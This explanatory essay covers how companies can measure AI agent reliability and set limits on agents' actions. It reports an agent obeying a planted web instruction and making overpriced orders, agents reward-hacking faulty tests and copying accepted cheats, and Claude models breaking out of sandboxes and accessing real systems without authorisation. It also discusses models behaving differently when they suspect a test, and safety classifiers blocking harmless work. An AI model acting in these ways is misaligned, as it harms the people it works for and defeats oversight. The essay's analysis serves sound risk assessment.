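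The trend in time horizons is more certain than the exact figures. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

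A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and this measure counts harmless and ruinous failures equally. A company that needs 99% success would have to give the model much shorter tasks. Progress is also harder to measure on tasks whose answers are hard to check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

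### Agentic tasks that can be scored

Net benefit can still work when an agent takes many steps but ends with one decision from a short list. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent must find out whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's records, applies a clinical standard and answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". Net benefit can work here because each case is one question about one patient, a reference answer exists, and the agent's searches don't change the records.

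Chatrath and colleagues look for the policy that reaches a target success rate with the least human review, then test it on cases they had not used to choose it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching a 76% target required people to review 39.2% of audits with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5, so a hospital using Sonnet 5 would do 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 audits. The result depends on an assumption about how often reviewers are right.

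The method treats all failures alike unless the user adds a separate limit on losses. For the kidney audit, a hospital could use net benefit to distinguish between failures by deciding how many needless follow-ups it would accept to find one injury. Audits that end in "indeterminate" would go to a clinician, whose decisions would count towards the result.

Many larger jobs contain a part that fits the formula. A coding agent that builds a whole program is hard to score, but one that reviews proposed changes and blocks those with a serious bug makes a yes-or-no decision on each change. Engineers can check a sample of both the blocked and the allowed changes.

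The company could score the purchasing agent on routine reorders of returnable items from approved suppliers. Suppose staff would otherwise place these orders correctly, a correct order by the agent saves €10 of their time, and a wrong one costs an extra €15 to return. The exchange rate is then 1.5, which corresponds to a threshold of 60%. If the agent gets 90% of orders right, its net benefit is 0.90 − 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.75, or €7.50 an order before the cost of running the agent. That figure holds only while every mistake costs about €15, so the company can't use it to justify letting the agent buy a €20,000 scanner.

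## Rare, severe and linked failures, and the limits set on them

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers. Each payment it handles saves the company $20 in staff time, but there is a small chance that it sends $1 million to a fraudster. One such loss cancels the gains from 50,000 payments, so the exchange rate is 50,000. The company should therefore let the agent work alone only if each payment has a better than 99.998% chance of avoiding the loss.

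The net benefit formula works with numbers like these, but a single rare loss can greatly change the average it relies on. If an agent makes 10,000 payments without a large loss, its average gain is $20, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero because every payment had the same result. One large loss would have turned that gain into an average loss of $80. The trial also hardly distinguishes a good agent from a ruinous one. If the true rate of loss is one in 20,000, the agent loses the company an average of $30 a payment, yet it had a 61% chance of finishing the trial without a loss. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the agent makes an average of $10 a payment and had a 90% chance of the same result.

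### How many clean runs it takes

If n independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. It holds because a system with failure rate r completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−nr), which falls to 5% when nr is about 3. To rule out a rate worse than one in 50,000, the company therefore needs about 150,000 runs without a failure, which takes about two years at 200 payments a day. If one failure occurs, it needs about 237,000 runs in total.

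Even 150,000 clean runs would show only that the agent probably doesn't lose money. The company would need 300,000 to be equally sure that the agent makes at least $10 per payment.

These figures also depend on the company knowing how large the worst loss could be. If the agent could lose $10 million, the number of runs rises from 150,000 to 1.5 million. More capable models may do more damage when they go wrong. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (its published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model its best-aligned so far and the one that probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk. Harmful actions had become rarer, but each could do more harm. If they become ten times rarer and each does 20 times the damage, expected harm doubles.

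The same arithmetic applies in safety engineering. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average because an average can hide rare disasters. They cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets that target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also model the separate ways a system can fail.

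The company can do something similar. Suppose a large loss requires the agent to attempt a fraudulent payment and a second check to miss it. About 3,000 runs without an attempt would show that attempts occur in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, and 300 staged frauds, if the check caught them all, would show that it misses fewer than one in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of one in 100,000 for the large loss, using 3,300 tests instead of 300,000.

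The multiplication is valid only if the check doesn't tend to fail on the same payments as the agent. If the check is another copy of the same model, a forged invoice that fools one may well fool both. The true rate could then be close to one in 1,000, and the expected loss could be close to $1,000 a payment.

### Copies that fail together

Copies of a model share its flaws, so they can fail together. Suppose the company with 20 clinics runs a copy of its purchasing agent at each one, and each copy has a 1% chance a year of causing a $50,000 loss. The expected total loss is $10,000 a year whether or not the failures are linked, so net benefit, which is an average, is the same either way. But the risk of a very large loss is different. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing $200,000 or more in a year is about one in 23,000. If a single flaw triggers all of them at once, there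 is a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million, which could close the company.

Linked failures weaken the evidence too. The company might collect its 150,000 clean runs by putting the payment agent through 50 test scenarios 3,000 times each. If failure depends mostly on the scenario, those runs are worth only about 50 independent tests. The company can then conclude only that the agent probably fails in fewer than 6% of scenarios, assuming the 50 are a fair sample of what the agent will encounter.

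### Errors that build on unreviewed errors

An agent's error can also repeat, or feed into its later work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before anybody reviews them, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order.

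Their cost model includes this effect. Let a be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm of an unreviewed action when nearly all the others are reviewed. The number β sets how quickly that harm grows as more actions go unreviewed. The expected cost per action is:

T(a) = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

If β is zero, the company should review everything when h is above c and nothing when it is below. If β is positive and h is below c, the cost is lowest at:

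a* = (c − h) / (2 × β × h)

When this comes to more than 1, the agent should do everything alone.

Say a review costs $3, h is $1 and β is 1.5:

| Share of actions without review | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|
| 0% | $3.00 |
| 67% | $2.33 |
| 78% | $2.35 |
| 100% | $2.50 |

The company benefits from some autonomy here, but not from full autonomy. Darapaneni and colleagues put the optimum at 78% autonomy for an agent whose harm per action is a third of the review cost. That figure fits a ratio of 0.3, whereas a ratio of exactly one third gives 67%. The company should therefore review a third of the actions rather than about a fifth, although the difference in cost is only two cents an action.

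The value of β matters far more. At the same prices, the agent should take only a third of its actions alone if β is 3, and all of them if β is 1 or less. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the harm or its growth in a real deployment. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error.

A rare, severe loss makes h just as uncertain. For the payment agent, a loss rate of one in 50,000 makes h $20, so a company that can review a payment for $3 should review them all. At a rate of one in a million, h is $1 and the table above applies again. To show that the rate is that low, the company would need three million runs without such a loss.

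Errors also accumulate when agents delegate to other agents. Darapaneni and colleagues assume that each handover loses 3% of what the user intended, and calculate that five handovers lose 14% and ten lose 26%. The calculation treats handovers as independent, but like the steps of a single task, they are unlikely to be. The researchers recommend that at least one agent in the chain check its work against an independent source.

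### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides better evidence on linked failures, from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent sessions. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

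Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could see what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The cheating rate therefore isn't a fixed property of the model. In a team of 16 agents that each cheat 7% of the time, there is a 69% chance that at least one cheats, and if the system accepts that cheat, nearly all the others may cheat too.

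Many agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that had been caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% for one that the system had already accepted.

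Cheating carried over only partly to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem, against 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, one planted cheater raised the share of cheats on the first problem from 11% to 30% over three rounds. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

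Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and planted the first cheat, and no task could be passed honestly, so the percentages are a poor forecast for ordinary work. But a company that plans to run agents in teams should also test them in teams, and it should mark work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see.

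### When behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

The company could quickly collect 150,000 simulated runs. Those runs would help only if the agent behaved the same way with real money, and recent models often suspect they are being tested.

Published failure rates vary greatly with the conditions. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model behaved roughly like its earlier model Opus 4.8, but noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 43 runs of a hacking exercise in which the model had internet access and none of its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

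Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later found the fourth among transcripts that the search had missed, and a wider search of about 481 million turned up no others as severe. These rates range from less than one in 100 million (four in 481 million) to about one in five (nine in 43), and none of them is the rate for an agent that pays invoices.

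Those models may have been bolder because they believed nothing was real. A model that believes it is being watched may instead be more careful, which would make its test results look too good. In November 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model isolated (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

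But Mythos 5.2 also suspected tests more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's own audits. In 43% of transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Using a different measure, the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

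cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. A worst case shows why that matters. Suppose the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspected one in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, its 3.1% failure rate would come entirely from the other 57%, where the rate would be 5.4%. If it suspected one in 96% of them, the rate in the rest would be 78%. The three percentages come from different tests, so neither result is an estimate, and awareness may have had no effect at all. But without knowing the effect, a company can't tell whether the rate in use will be close to 3% or many times higher.

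### Limits on risk and on capability

Because rare losses are hard to measure, regulators and developers often set absolute limits, which rule an option out however large its benefits. The most direct limits are on the risk itself, like the aviation target. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that limits on risk are more principled than limits on what a model can do, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds. A company can test whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, but it can't run enough trials to count how often somebody would use that help to kill people.

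The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it define measurable tiers of risk, mostly in terms of capabilities, and leave a safety margin for what their tests may have missed. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable. The code sets no numerical limit on the probability of a disaster, so its strictness depends heavily on the limits each company sets.

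Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 applies such thresholds. A model reaches the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It reaches the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above the first and below the second, with some uncertainty, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. It also raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain.

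Likelihoods stated in words are hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other claims, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If the first phrase means 1% to 5% and the second means 50% to 80%, the chance that such misalignment exists and its harm is not mitigated ranges from 0.2% to 2.5%. These percentages are illustrative, but someone weighing that risk against the benefits of deployment could reach opposite conclusions at the two ends of the range.

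Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that these assessments ultimately rest on impressions. Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the scores rise with each model, and the company then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the second biological threshold but asks what score would have put it above.

They disagree more sharply about a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR (2026), which tested Mythos 5.2 before release, thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate such research, but was uncertain. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold, citing a later METR estimate that AI was already speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for AI research and for new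 weapons earlier in the year. Some revision is reasonable as knowledge improves, but a threshold restrains a company less if the company can move it when a model comes close.

### Caps on what an agent may do

Limits on an agent's permissions are easier to check, because they reduce the possible loss without anyone having to estimate its probability. If the bank stops the payment agent from losing more than $10,000 in total before a person looks at the account, the break-even rate rises from one in 50,000 to one in 500. The company then needs 1,500 clean runs, about a week's payments, instead of 150,000.

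The cap has to apply to the total across all orders and agents. Darapaneni and colleagues' purchasing agent had a limit of 50,000 rupees (several hundred dollars) per order. Each of its 40 overpriced orders could have been within that limit, yet together they could have come to two million rupees. A limit per agent has the same weakness, since 20 copies of an agent with $10,000 each could lose $200,000 to the same fraud. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that no agent in a chain pass on more authority than it received. But an agent with a $10,000 limit could follow that rule and still give ten others $10,000 each, so the company also has to make them share the original $10,000.

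The bank or the payment software should enforce a spending cap, because an agent that can find another set of credentials may get around a limit written into its instructions. Money is unusually easy to cap. For an agent that works with patient records, the nearest equivalent might be permission to read files but not delete them, which would not prevent a leak.

Caps and reviews have costs too. Darapaneni and colleagues borrow a result from information security by Gordon and Loeb, who found that, under broad assumptions, spending on protection should never exceed about 37% of the expected loss. If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of losing $1 million on each payment, the expected loss is $10 a payment and the limit is about $3.70. This limit is of limited practical use because it depends on the loss rate, which the company can't measure. It also assumes that the company cares only about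 expected cost, so one that a single loss would bankrupt could reasonably spend more.

### Releasing in stages

A company can raise the cap as evidence accumulates, at the same $20 gain per payment:

| Cap on the total loss | Break-even rate of losses | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |

The company could use the first cap until it has 15,000 clean payments, then the second until it has 150,000. These payments come from real use, so it matters less if the agent behaves differently in tests, and the company risks far less while it learns. But the evidence carries over only if the agent fails in the same ways at every stage. Fraudsters have more reason to attack an agent that can pay out $1 million, and a clean record at $10,000 is no evidence that the agent would withstand attacks nobody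 had yet tried.

AI developers also stage releases by user. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, to paying customers generally. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division for a single underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, while organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields.

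This arrangement makes sense because vetting lowers the share of requests that are harmful, so a strict filter would wrongly refuse many more requests for each harmful one it stopped. But vetting does not prevent harm that the model causes by itself. In the nine runs reported by the UK AI Security Institute, for example, the user was a government body testing the model.

### The price of a hard limit

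Suppose the company decides that it will accept at most a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, and that it makes 10,000 payments a year. It has three ways to use the agent, and for now its own staff never make the million-dollar mistake. (All the figures are invented.)

| Option | Savings per payment | Chance of the loss per payment | Expected gain per year | Chance of the loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
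| Agent pays alone | $20 | 1 in 200,000 | $150,000 | 4.9% |
| Staff approve large payments | $12 | 1 in 2,000,000 | $115,000 | 0.5% |
| Agent only drafts payments | $4 | None | $40,000 | 0% |

The limit costs the company $35,000 a year because it rules out the option with the highest expected gain. Economists call this cost the shadow price of the limit. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the term to laws that require human review of certain decisions regardless of cost.

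The objection to hard limits is that they ignore how much benefit is given up. The 1% limit would rule out the first option even if the agent saved $2,000 per payment. The people who lose the benefit may also have had no say in the limit. For example, Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5.1 still block some harmless work because the company wanted a wider safety margin, and a researcher whose project is stopped gains little from that margin.

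A limit can increase risk if it ignores what would happen without the AI system. Suppose that staff do make the mistake, once in 100,000 payments. Without the agent, the company has a 9.5% chance of the loss each year. Letting the agent make payments alone would roughly halve that chance, but the limit forbids it. If there were no safer option, applying the limit only to the AI system would leave the company worse off. It should either apply the same limit to its staff or limit how much risk the agent adds to the risk staff already cause.

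The case for the limit starts with the fact that expected gains are long-run averages, which a company can't collect if it goes bankrupt first. In the table, the first two options would be equally good if the loss were $1.78 million instead of $1 million. If a $1 million loss would do at least $1.78 million of damage once the company counts cancelled contracts and lost jobs, the limit agrees with the calculation. A limit can therefore account for harms that are hard to price.

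The limit also guards against mistakes in the estimates. The company needs about 600,000 runs without a loss to show that the first option's loss rate is as low as one in 200,000. With only 150,000, the rate could still be one in 50,000, and the expected gain could be zero. The second option's rate is even harder to verify directly, but the company can test the approval step separately. And when the harm would fall on outsiders, as with a biological weapon, there is little reason to count the company's gains as compensation.

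Net benefit is still useful to a company that accepts a hard limit. Once the limit rules out the first option, approving large payments has a net benefit $75,000 a year higher than having the agent only draft them. A company that looked only at risk would choose drafting, or no agent at all. Bringing the first option within the limit, for example with a better fraud check, would be worth up to $35,000 a year at the current savings.

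Developers can look for the same kind of improvement. Pogorelec reports that in early tests Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, with safeguards that Anthropic considers just as strong. If Anthropic is right, users regain some of the benefit they had lost to the limit, with no added risk of misuse.
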